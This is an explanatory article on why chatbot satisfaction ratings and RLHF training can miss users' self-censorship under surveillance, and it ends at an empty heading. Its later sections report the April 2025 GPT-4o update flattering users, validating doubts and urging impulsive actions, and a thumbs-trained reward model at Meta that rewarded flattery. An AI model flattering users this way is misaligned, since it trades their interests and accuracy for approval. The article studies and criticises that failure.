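# Why satisfaction ratings can hide behavioral chilling effects of AI systems

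## What do satisfaction ratings record, and what is a chilling effect?

A satisfaction rating is a user's report of how much they liked a response or a product, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, four stars out of five for a chatbot, or a short survey. Developers of AI systems use these ratings to help judge their products. A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from legitimate activity because they fear being watched, judged or punished. The term comes from American free speech law, and researchers now apply it to search engines, social media and other digital services. Satisfaction ratings can easily miss the activity lost this way.

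A high satisfaction rating and a chilling effect can occur together, as an invented case shows. Marta works in the accounts department of a company that gives its staff a chatbot for questions about internal rules. She uses it for travel expenses and holiday allowances, finds it quick and accurate, and rates it 5 out of 5 in a survey. Then she learns that the company logs every chat. She had planned to ask how long sick pay lasts, because she has a back operation coming, but she never does. She rated the chatbot honestly, since it did well on everything she asked, but the company has no record of her question about sick pay.

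### The kinds of rating

Ratings differ in who gives them, when, and what they cover. Developers often use them alongside a similar measure, preference comparisons, in which someone judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

| Kind | Who gives it | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A user who chooses to click | Right after an answer | One response |
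| Star score | A user, often at the product's request | After a conversation, or at any time in an app store | A conversation or the whole product |
| Survey answer | Users whom the developer or an employer asks | After a session, or after weeks of use | A session or the whole product |
| Preference comparison | Paid raters, sometimes users | While both responses are on the screen | Two responses to one prompt |

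What users are asked to rate limits what a developer can learn. A thumbs-down applies to a particular answer, which the developer may be able to read together with the question, but a survey score may come with no conversation at all. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks users of its programming tool Claude Code, "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic says it records only the rating, with no transcript or other data from the session. Users can send a transcript through a separate feedback command, and the company keeps those transcripts for five years. This survey design protects users' privacy, but nobody can tell from the score what the session was about or what the user kept out of it.

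Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a test feature that lets administrators at business customers ask their staff short questions inside Claude and read the combined answers. Its stated purpose is to learn what people do with Claude and what gets in their way, so an employer could use it to ask directly about hesitation, which isn't possible with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. In a company like Marta's, though, the administrators asking the questions would work for the same employer that keeps the logs.

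All these judgments can shape the models themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments of responses, typically preference comparisons, and train a second model, the reward model, to score responses as the human judges would. They then train the AI model to produce responses that earn high scores. Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* quotes OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as saying that before this step it fine-tunes a pre-trained model on ideal responses written by humans. Training can also use clicks from ordinary users, as when OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT in an April 2025 update. Ratings can also affect whether a new model is released. OpenAI runs an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions, and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences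 and usage patterns. Usage patterns are a behavioral measure, meaning they record what people did rather than what they said, so the company does not rely on stated liking alone. Even so, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's admission that in the April update it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

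### From fear of the law to fear of data

The idea of a chilling effect developed in American courts after the Second World War, when judges used it against broad anti-communist laws. Justice William Brennan explained the reasoning in a 1964 libel case, *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Alabama law required critics of public officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Brennan argued that people would then hold back even true criticism, because they might doubt they could prove it in court or fear the expense of trying.

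The legal scholar Frederick Schauer built a theory on such cases in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), writing that "the very essence of a chilling effect is an act of deterrence." In his account, people weigh risks, and even someone who knows that an act is lawful may rationally stay silent because a court could rule wrongly and because of the cost of a defense. Under this theory, Marta would estimate the chance that a manager reads her question and marks her down as unreliable, and decide that the answer is not worth the risk.

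Courts have had trouble with harms that consist of something not happening. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs argued that army surveillance of lawful protest groups had chilled their speech, and the Supreme Court ruled that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for objective harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists said they avoided confidential phone conversations because the government might be listening. They lost because they could not show that anyone had intercepted their calls or was likely to. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026) object in *Chill* that the majority overlooked the injury, which was the loss of conversations that the threat of surveillance had prevented, whether or not anyone was listening. A developer who searches chat logs for a chilling effect has much the same problem of proof, because the logs don't contain the conversations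 that users avoided.

Later critics have challenged the psychology in Schauer's theory. In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney cites a large body of research finding that people seldom know the law and often do not weigh drawbacks and benefits as the theory requires. Researchers who measured the deterrent effect of legal sanctions often found it small. Penney instead attributes chilling effects to conformity, in which people who are unsure how to act do what others do or would approve of.

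Penney cites a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif sat people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary and its movement an optical illusion, and people on their own gave widely varying estimates. In groups of three, speaking aloud, they converged on a common figure, and they kept to it when they later judged alone. The result supports the claim that uncertainty leads people to conform, but the participants had nothing to fear. Extending the result to surveillance is an inference, and Penney presents it as one. He reasons that chilling effects usually stem from uncertainty about laws and about who is watching.

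If a chill makes people conform, as his account holds, they may keep talking but say safer things. In *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Penney names four factors that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, a threat aimed at the person, and the power of whoever is watching. At least three apply to Marta, because the company logs her chats, she doesn't know who reads them, and the reader may have a say over her job. Penney also argues that people often hold back without being aware of it. If he is right, some chilled users could not report the chill in a survey even if they answered honestly.

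The conformity account risks being too broad. *Book review* (Chen, 2026), which discusses Penney's later book on the subject, illustrates the account with a bus stop where passengers line up, though no rule requires it, because anyone who cuts in may be scolded. Hardly anyone would consider it a loss that people don't cut in. The definition must therefore keep some requirement that the abandoned activity be legitimate and worth having, which was central to the legal idea.

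*The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance*, by Büchi, Festic and Latzer, keeps that requirement but examines deterrence by dataveillance instead of by courts. Dataveillance is the automated, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces by companies or states. The paper opens with a graduate student who wanted to comment on a US order suspending visa renewals but kept quiet for fear that the comment might count against the student's own renewal. Nobody had threatened the student, and the rules on how officials use such traces were opaque.

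Büchi and colleagues break the process into steps that researchers can test separately. First, an event, perhaps a news report about a data scandal, heightens a person's sense that someone is collecting their data. The person then thinks it more likely that communicating online will have bad consequences. This worsens their attitude toward communicating online and weakens their intention to do it. In this model, the belief causes the chilling effect, so the effect can occur even where nobody reads the logs. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues stress that the watcher may be a company and that the activity may be as ordinary as typing a search query or clicking a link. A question to a workplace chatbot leaves a similar digital trace.

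### Three forms of holding back

A chilling effect can take the form of avoidance, self-censorship or a workaround. Avoidance means not using a system, or not using it for certain subjects. Marta avoids a single topic and still asks about travel expenses. Self-censorship means using the system but leaving out or softening what the user would otherwise have said. A colleague of hers might ask for the general rules on long absences without mentioning the depression behind the question, and would get only general rules. A workaround reaches the same goal in another way, such as through coded wording, a second account or another tool. Someone who asks a public chatbot about sick pay on a private phone gets an answer, though it may not fit the company's contracts.

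The legal scholar Helen Norton, in the abstract of a 2025 article that LexBlog reproduces, likewise observes that fearful speakers express themselves less or differently. Whether workarounds count as chilling is less settled. Büchi and colleagues treat extra data protection as a separate response, which people may choose instead of holding back or alongside it. But they also cite, as evidence of chilling, a Norwegian survey in which people had chosen to talk face to face rather than electronically because they were unsure what might later happen to the traces. The user of a workaround may lose little, but the developer still can't see the conversation, which is reason enough to count workarounds among the things ratings miss.

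### Behavior that looks similar

Suppose an employee plans to have the chatbot write a fake doctor's note but drops the plan after hearing about the logs. The company wanted this result, and Schauer called such cases "benign deterrence". This employee and Marta may be equally nervous, but they differ in what they gave up. The same notice about logging can stop both of them, so a drop in forged notes is no evidence that employees are still asking honest questions.

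A refusal, by contrast, comes after the user has asked. If Marta types her question and the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss medical matters, the exchange is in the log and she can give it a thumbs-down. The refusal may then cause a chilling effect if she takes it as a warning and asks nothing more about her health.

Sensible caution about privacy is harder to separate from a chilling effect. An employee who asks a chatbot about sick pay loses nothing by leaving out her insurance number, which the chatbot does not need. Festic and colleagues therefore distinguish chilling effects from privacy management, which is how people protect themselves and decide what to disclose. The two can overlap, because sensible caution can still cause a loss. The lawyers in *Clapper* had good reason to stay off the phone, since they had a duty to protect their clients' confidences, but they still lost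 useful conversations.

People also abandon tools that work badly. An employee who stops asking about leave because the chatbot twice gave her the wrong number of days is dissatisfied, and a low rating would capture that fairly well. In a count of questions per topic, her silence looks the same as Marta's. The difference is whether each woman would ask if nobody could trace the question to her. Büchi and colleagues faced this difficulty when they surveyed Swiss internet users. They wrote the suspected cause into the survey statements, with phrases such as "because such data traces on the internet could harm me", so that more obvious reasons for not looking something up, such as lack of interest, would not obscure the subtler one. This approach relies on respondents to judge why they acted as they did.

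### When a chill is a harm, and to whom

Much restraint is harmless, and Penney allows that some chilling effects are good. A person who deletes a cruel message because others would see it has probably done a little good. A chilling effect is harmful when it stops legitimate activity that has value for someone.

The first person harmed by a chilling effect is the one who holds back. Marta may return to work too early, or take unpaid leave when she had a right to paid leave. Büchi and colleagues write that autonomy, well-being and participation in democracy are also at stake. They expect some people to be more exposed than others; noncitizens, for instance, may be much warier of posting anything critical of a government. They also suggest that people hold back sharply after each data scandal and then relax, but perhaps not all the way, so that a series of scandals would slowly lower the normal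 level of free communication. Testing this long-run hypothesis would take studies that follow the same people over time.

Chilling effects also harm people other than those who stay silent. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky argue for strong legal protection largely on the ground that free speech benefits society, so suppressing it harms society as well as the speaker. The same is true on a small scale inside a company. If twenty employees have Marta's question and none of them types it, the personnel department never learns that its sick-pay rules confuse people, and the chatbot's developer never learns whether the system can explain them.

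## How can ratings stay high while people hold back?

An average rating covers only people who asked something, stayed with the product and chose to rate it. In statistical notation it is

E[satisfaction | asked, stayed, rated]

where E means the average and the vertical bar means "among cases where this is true". A chilling effect can remove people or questions from those cases, and the average then describes a smaller and different group, not everyone affected.

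*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) draws a related distinction for thumbs ratings. Let Y be 1 if a person would find a response satisfactory and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the user rated it. A developer wants to know E[Y], the share of all responses that are satisfactory, but the raw share of thumbs-up estimates E[Y | R = 1], the share among rated responses only. The paper proposes a statistical correction for the difference. Even a perfect correction would leave out Marta's unasked question about sick pay, because E[Y] covers only conversations that took place.

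### People drop the difficult questions

Suppose that 1,000 users ask a chatbot 8,000 ordinary questions a week and 2,000 sensitive ones, such as questions about debts or depression. On average, they rate answers to the ordinary questions 4.4 out of 5 and answers to the sensitive ones 3.2, because those are harder to answer well. Then users learn that someone may be reading the logs, and they cut their sensitive questions to 800 a week.

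Before: (8,000 × 4.4 + 2,000 × 3.2) ÷ 10,000 = 4.16

After: (8,000 × 4.4 + 800 × 3.2) ÷ 8,800 = 4.29

The average rating rises by 0.13, although no answer has improved and users have held back 1,200 questions they wanted to ask. A developer who had updated the model that week might well credit the update for the rise.

These figures assume that users rate sensitive and ordinary answers equally often, whether they rate every answer or one in a hundred. The average would still rise if users rated sensitive answers at a different rate from ordinary ones, as long as both rates stayed the same after the chill began. The rise does depend on sensitive answers getting lower scores, and on the chill changing little besides the number of sensitive questions. The table shows what happens when these conditions vary.

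| Condition | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Users rate both kinds of answer equally often | 4.16 | 4.29 |
| Users always rate sensitive answers three times as often as ordinary ones | 3.89 | 4.12 |
| Both kinds of answer average 4.4 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Sensitive answers average 4.8 | 4.48 | 4.44 |
| After the chill, users become four times as likely to rate a sensitive answer | 4.16 | 4.06 |
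| After the chill, ordinary answers average only 4.2 | 4.16 | 4.11 |

Sensitive answers might average 4.8 if users were grateful for help they could not easily get elsewhere, and losing those questions would then lower the overall average. The overall average would also fall if the people who still asked sensitive questions rated the answers more often, but they would have to rate more than 2.5 times as often as before to outweigh the missing questions. If the logging made users like the whole chatbot less, a drop of 0.15 points in their scores for ordinary answers would be enough to lower the overall average.

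Ratings can therefore reflect a chilling effect when users blame the chatbot for what scared them. Marta didn't blame it, and she kept giving it full marks for its help with travel expenses. If most users are like her, the average rating may not change.

Sorting the scores by topic would not help much, because sensitive answers average 3.2 both before and after the chill. If users rate one answer in a hundred, the weekly number of ratings falls from 100 to 88, which ordinary variation could easily produce. But ratings of sensitive answers fall from 20 to 8, and a developer who counted ratings by topic might notice that.

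### People leave

A chilling effect can also make people stop using a product. Suppose 900 of a product's 1,000 users would rate it 4.3 on average and the other 100 would rate it 2.5. The average in a survey of all 1,000 is (900 × 4.3 + 100 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000 = 4.12. If the 100 leave, the average in the next survey is 4.30. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, a form of selection bias that comes from measuring only those who remain.

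Departures raise the average rating only if the people who leave were less satisfied than those who stay, and people who leave because they fear being watched may not have been. If the 100 people who left had averaged 4.9, their departure would have lowered the average from 4.36 to 4.30, and the developer would have had a reason to look for the cause.

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) say in *Beyond Benchmarks* that survivorship bias may have distorted their survey of chat assistant users. In late 2025 they recruited people through Reddit and professional networks and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, the assistants they had used in the past six months. ChatGPT averaged 3.78 among 139 users. Those who had used it longest were slightly more satisfied, which is consistent with dissatisfied users having left. Daily users rated it 3.89 and less frequent users 3.28, perhaps because people cut down on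 a tool they dislike. Because the survey was conducted only once, it can't establish how many people had left or why.

Of the survey's 170 respondents, 82% used two or more assistants, so they could also avoid one assistant for certain subjects only. Someone worried about one company's logs can take sensitive questions to a competitor and still report being satisfied in the first company's survey.

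The online marketplace eBay provides better evidence that disappointed customers leave. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, followed 935,326 buyers who joined in 2011, 38% of whom bought only once. They graded each seller by the share of all the seller's transactions that had brought positive feedback, a figure buyers could not see. Customers of sellers in the top quarter were about four percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than customers of sellers in the bottom quarter. In an experiment, eBay then listed better sellers higher in the search results for a random group of users, and that group came back more often. Bad experiences therefore drive some customers away, and if they leave without giving feedback, the remaining ratings are too favorable. However, the study has no evidence that any of these disappointed buyers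 were afraid.

Asking more customers for ratings doesn't bring back the ones who left. In October 2019 the video game store Steam began prompting players for a review after about three hours of play. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 21.6 million reviews and compared those written just before the three-hour mark with those written just after it. After Steam introduced the prompt, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the mark as just below it, and the gap in the share of positive reviews between the two groups had widened by 6.6 percentage points.

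The prompt also made the ratings less responsive. Chen and colleagues looked for months in which reviews from the first two hours of play turned worse, and checked whether a rating label with fixed boundaries, such as "mostly positive", would have changed. Based on reviews from just above three hours, the label would have responded to 42% of these downturns before the prompt and 12% afterwards, while the rate just below three hours changed little. Faults that developers publicly acknowledged still lowered the overall score, because they led players to complain. By the same reasoning, prompted ratings might reflect a chilling effect that makes people complain, but probably not one that makes them leave quietly.

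Some people never start using a product. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) describes "acquisition bias" as one reason online ratings run high, since people tend to buy what they expect to like. An employee who distrusts the company chatbot from the first day and never opens it will not receive the survey that follows a session.

### Few people rate

Even people who ask questions and keep using a system seldom rate it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, the developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues also had a language model classify the tone of the developers' messages. It found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns, so most of the negative turns received no rating. Developers whose messages were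 more negative in the first four weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the next four, though the correlation was weak, at 0.15.

Missing ratings distort an average only if the people who rate differ from those who don't, and which way they differ seems to depend on the product. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that dissatisfied users of AI systems are more likely to respond, which makes raw ratings too low. They cite a deployed system in which 34% of rated responses were satisfactory, compared with an estimated 83% of all responses, a figure from their own earlier publication. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, cautions that thumbs ratings of Claude may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations.

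Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, analyzed 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002, in which buyer and seller could each rate the other or stay silent. About 99% of the buyers' ratings were positive, but Dellarocas and Wood estimated that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, while 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. They counted how often each pattern of feedback occurred, such as a positive rating from the seller followed by silence from the buyer. Assuming that nobody deliberately misreported, they then worked out which mix of satisfied and dissatisfied traders was most likely to have produced those patterns. By their estimate, the mildly dissatisfied were less likely to leave feedback than the satisfied, while the very dissatisfied were more willing to speak up.

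Later records from eBay support the idea that some people who leave no feedback had bad experiences. Nosko and Tadelis found that in October 2011 buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of more than 44 million transactions but opened formal disputes over more than 1%, although a dispute takes much more effort. Airbnb tested this directly by offering some guests a coupon to review places that had no reviews yet. Fradkin and Holtz (2022) report in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that the additional reviews were more negative on average.

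A constant bias in who rates would not by itself hide a chill, since a developer could still see the average change. A chill that also changed who rates would be harder to see. When a user clicks a thumb on one of Claude's answers, Anthropic receives the conversation up to that point and, according to *Who's in Charge?*, keeps it longer than ordinary chats. A user who worries about records therefore has a reason not to rate a sensitive conversation, even a disappointing one. Suppose the users in the first example still asked all 2,000 sensitive questions but rated those answers only half as often as the ordinary ones. The average would rise from 4.16 to 4.27, even though every question would still be in the logs.

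Whether ratings reveal a chilling effect depends partly on how strongly people feel. Someone who discovers that a manager has read a private chat may well leave a bad rating, as eBay's angriest customers did, but a person who has only toned down a question probably won't bother.

### People come to want less

A person who loses an option may stop wanting it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when it shifts to fit what is available without the person intending it. His title comes from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox would truthfully report that it did not mind going without grapes.

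The economist Amartya Sen used this idea to argue against measuring people's well-being by how satisfied they say they are. He cited a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, even though widows in India were generally severely deprived at the time. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a southern Indian village without reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about these conditions until a government program encouraged them to see their situation differently.

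Losing a chatbot's answer about sick pay is a far smaller deprivation, but it could distort a survey in the same way. Chen and colleagues cite a long-standing theory that satisfaction depends on how an experience compares with expectations. If Marta comes to see the chatbot as a tool for travel expenses, it will meet her expectations every time, and her rating of 5 out of 5 will be sincere.

Lowered expectations can keep ratings high only if the chill lasts long enough for users to adjust, and if they judge the product by what they now expect of it rather than what they once hoped it would do. Ratings would be most informative soon after the chill began, while people still felt the loss. They might dip and then recover, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away. New employees might also give lower scores than longer-serving colleagues if they had felt free to ask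 anything in their previous jobs.

Evidence that users of AI systems adapt in this way is thin. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher than did people who had tried another assistant first. This fits the idea that people judge a tool by what they are used to, but those who started with a competitor may simply have preferred it. The survey questions did not cover fear of being watched.

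People can also stop wanting something for good reasons. Marta might discover that a colleague in the personnel department explains sick pay better than any chatbot, and then she has lost little. Her rating would be the same whether she stopped asking the chatbot for that reason or because she feared the logs. One way to tell would be to stop the logging and see whether she started asking again.

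### People hide a low opinion

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He defines it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). Someone who avoids asking a chatbot about illness for fear that a manager might see the question may also avoid rating the chatbot 2 out of 5 for fear that the manager will see the score.

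Kuran's account applies to ratings only if users believe that someone can trace a score to them and that a low score would displease someone whose opinion matters to them. Users could easily believe this if their manager chose the chatbot and is proud of it. Pressure can also lower scores, as when an employee underrates the chatbot because colleagues resent it as a threat to their jobs.

Online marketplaces offer some evidence that fear of consequences affects ratings. Until 2008, an eBay seller who received a negative rating could give the buyer one in return. Dellarocas and Wood found that traders were more likely to leave an unfavorable rating after receiving one. After receiving a favorable rating, mildly dissatisfied traders were more likely to keep their complaints to themselves. Nosko and Tadelis mention sellers who harassed buyers over bad reviews and one who sued. In an experiment,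 Airbnb hid reviews until both host and guest had written theirs, so neither could retaliate in a review. People wrote more reviews, and the average rating fell.

Fear of a bad rating in return cannot fully explain why negative feedback was rare on eBay, because it was still rare in 2011, three years after the company had stopped sellers from leaving it for buyers. The comparison with AI systems is also loose, because a chatbot doesn't publicly rate its users. They would have to fear an employer, a government or the company that runs the chatbot instead.

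In these marketplaces, much of the effect came from people saying nothing, whereas Kuran's term refers to people saying something false. If Marta skips the survey, the company can at least count a missing answer, but if she gives a 5 she doesn't mean, it can't tell her from a delighted user from the score alone.

Ratings could reveal the chilling effect if people trusted the survey more than the chat. Anthropic's survey in Claude Code records only the score, so a worried user who knew and believed this could safely give a low one. In a workplace, employees might feel able to object to the logging only in an anonymous survey. A sudden run of low scores could then be a protest against the employer, even though the chatbot's answers were as good as before.

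### People do not notice the loss or its cause

Users can complain only about things they notice. Kraishan (2026), in *The AI Invisibility Effect*, analyzed 1,484,633 reviews of 422 mobile apps. AI features were present in 47.4% of the apps. Among reviews of those apps, 23.7% mentioned AI, compared with 0.8% for the other apps. Across all reviews, including those of apps without AI, the figure was 11.9%.

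Kraishan takes this as a sign that people often use AI without recognizing it, but users may also notice an AI feature and see no reason to write about it. He acknowledges that telling these apart would take interviews or diaries. The study also concerns features that were on the screen. A question that a user decided not to ask is even harder to notice, so the figures only indirectly support the idea that people overlook chilling effects.

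A user could overlook a chilling effect in two ways. The change may be too gradual to notice, as when someone drops one subject this month and another the next. That would fit Penney's argument that people often hold back without being aware of it. Or the user may notice the change but blame something else, such as a lack of time. Neither is likely when the cause is obvious. An employee who deletes a half-written question after seeing a notice that the company records all chats knows why they deleted it and could report it.

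People do report problems they can see and name. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 26 of 170 answers about frustrations with AI assistants concerned refusals and content filters. In Kraishan's data, privacy was the most common worry in reviews that expressed a concern about AI, and the reviews that raised it averaged 2.18 stars. If users hold back because of a worry they can put into words, some may rate the product lower for it. But we can't tell from these reviews whether the people who worried about privacy had held anything back.

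A low score may also lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. Marta's colleague asked about long absences without mentioning her depression and received only general rules. If she has forgotten how much she left out, she may rate the answer 2 out of 5 for being vague. The developer might then train the chatbot to give longer answers, but hers would still contain only general rules.

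## What happens when ratings are used to train and approve AI models?

Developers use ratings both to train models and to decide whether to release new versions. A harm to users that the ratings miss can therefore affect the next model too. How this happens depends on the training calculations, which treat preference comparisons differently from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and on what else the developer checks before release.

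### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge will prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

Here x is the prompt, meaning the user's message and any conversation before it, and the vertical bar means "given". The function r gives each response a score, which the developer has to estimate because nobody can observe it directly. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that judges will choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

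To train a reward model, a developer collects comparisons and adjusts r until the predictions fit them. The loss measures how badly they fit:

loss = −Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

In comparison i, xᵢ is the prompt, yᵢ⁺ is the response the judge chose and yᵢ⁻ is the one the judge rejected. Σ denotes the sum over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Reducing the total therefore raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

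### Questions that nobody sends

The reward model's training loss includes only comparisons that somebody made. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the training as a fit to the preferences observed in the dataset. If Marta never types her question about sick pay, no comparison contains it, so it adds nothing to the loss. The reward model can still score an answer to such a question, but only by generalizing from other prompts.

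A developer can make up for the missing questions about illness by paying people to write some and compare the answers. The model may then handle the subject well. But those comparisons don't show that employees have stopped raising it, so the developer would need some other reason to think of illness.

Many training prompts come from real use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team drew prompts from user traffic and adjusted the sample to match either the makeup of that traffic or preset targets. In an A/B test, training a model on prompts from the latest version's traffic, rather than from earlier versions, raised a measure of how much active users engaged by 10.6%.

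Developers thus have a good reason to train on recent prompts, but these will contain less of whatever people have recently stopped mentioning. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions a week, the chill cut the share of questions on sensitive subjects from 20% to 9%. If the developer sampled comparisons in proportion to traffic, those subjects would have less than half their former weight in the training loss. The model might then improve more slowly on them, which would give people a second reason to stay away. This feedback loop is a conjecture, and sampling targets could prevent it if the developer had set them before the chill began.

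A self-censored question still enters the loss, but only in the version the user typed. When Marta's colleague leaves out her depression and asks for the general rules on long absences, a judge who compares two answers will reasonably choose the better summary of those rules. Training then makes the model better at answering the question she typed, while the question she had in mind contributes nothing to the loss.

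### Reactions that cancel out

The formula has a second blind spot, which affects even the questions people do send. Suppose that the score of every response to prompt x includes an amount c(x) that reflects how uneasy the user felt while typing it. For any response y, the new score is

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)

and the difference between two responses is

r′(x,A) − r′(x,B) = r(x,A) + c(x) − r(x,B) − c(x) = r(x,A) − r(x,B)

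Unease that lowers the scores of both answers equally does not change how often judges prefer one to the other. If two answers about sick pay score 3 and 2, and unease takes 5 points off both, they score −2 and −3, and judges still choose the first 73% of the time. The comparisons would look the same whether users were relaxed or frightened. They would also look the same if the deduction were the number of colleagues who had decided against sending the question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves that any quantity that depends only on the prompt cancels out in this way. It adds that the training loss does not directly show whether a response is good in absolute terms, since the better of two poor answers still wins.

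Nie and colleagues at Meta wanted to find the prompts their model handled worst, but low average reward scores didn't reliably identify them. The reward model's loss doesn't constrain how scores compare across prompts, and longer conversations got systematically lower scores whatever the quality of the answers. Choosing prompts by low average score would have included four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, so the team instead chose prompts whose responses had widely spread scores. A developer who used low reward scores to find chilled subjects could be misled in the same way.

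The cancellation applies only to what the two responses share. If one answer to a health question explains who can read the chat and the other does not, a judge may prefer the first, and the reward model can learn from that choice. Comparisons can therefore teach a model to treat nervous users well once they have asked, but they can't teach it much about an answer that satisfies a user and also discourages her from asking the next question, unless the judge foresees that she will stop.

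The next stage of training, reinforcement learning, doesn't supply the missing information. In the version Nie and colleagues describe, each prompt is a fixed piece of conversation and training changes only the model's final response to it, so the model gets no reward for making people more willing to ask.

### What thumbs add

Thumbs data have no second response to subtract. A developer can train a model to predict the chance that a user will give a thumbs-up to response y:

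P(thumbs-up | x, y) = σ(u(x,y))

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down depends on the score u of a single response, so effects that depend only on the prompt don't cancel as they do when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If unease about health questions lowers u from 1 to 0, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up falls from 73% to 50%. Thumbs ratings can therefore show that users are unhappy whenever a certain subject comes up, which comparisons can't. But they exist only when a user has a conversation and clicks to rate it.

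This extra information caused problems at Meta. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between kinds of request, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict thumbs fairly well from the kind of request alone. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question before it, so the model trained on thumbs favored long answers over clarifying questions. That bias could matter for self-censorship, because clarifying questions can draw out what someone like Marta's colleague has left unsaid. The model also rewarded flattery, because many people clicked at the end of a chat, where compliments and goodbyes are common.

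Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted thumbs ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used the predictions only as an additional score when selecting good responses for the model to imitate.

They were also wary because of version 12. A reward model had scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in a week-long A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team blamed excessive optimization against the reward model and afterwards aimed to keep this win rate below 65%. The episode shows that scores from a model of people's preferences can rise while use declines, but Nie and colleagues don't indicate that fear played any part.

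### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company gave a fuller explanation on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, saying that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

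The update combined several changes, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of the update without the ratings signal, so we can't tell how much of that shift the signal caused.

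Before the launch, the model did well in offline tests, which score its responses to a fixed set of prompts, and in A/B tests, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results. It launched the model because of those results, and later called this "the wrong call".

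By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had changed its mind about the model after seeing it in use. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

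The A/B tests missed the sycophancy even though they included usage patterns as well as ratings, so adding a behavioral measure does not guarantee that tests will catch the problem. OpenAI says the tests lacked the right signals for sycophancy, but does not say what the usage patterns showed.

An A/B test can also miss a chilling effect, because an effect that is equal in both groups cancels out, as in the preference formula. Suppose a company logs every chat and tests a new model against the old one. If both groups of users know about the logs and hold back equally, the comparison will show no difference, however many questions they have stopped asking. The test could detect a chill only if something in the new version caused it, for example if the model began mentioning what users had told it weeks earlier.

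### What developers test before a launch

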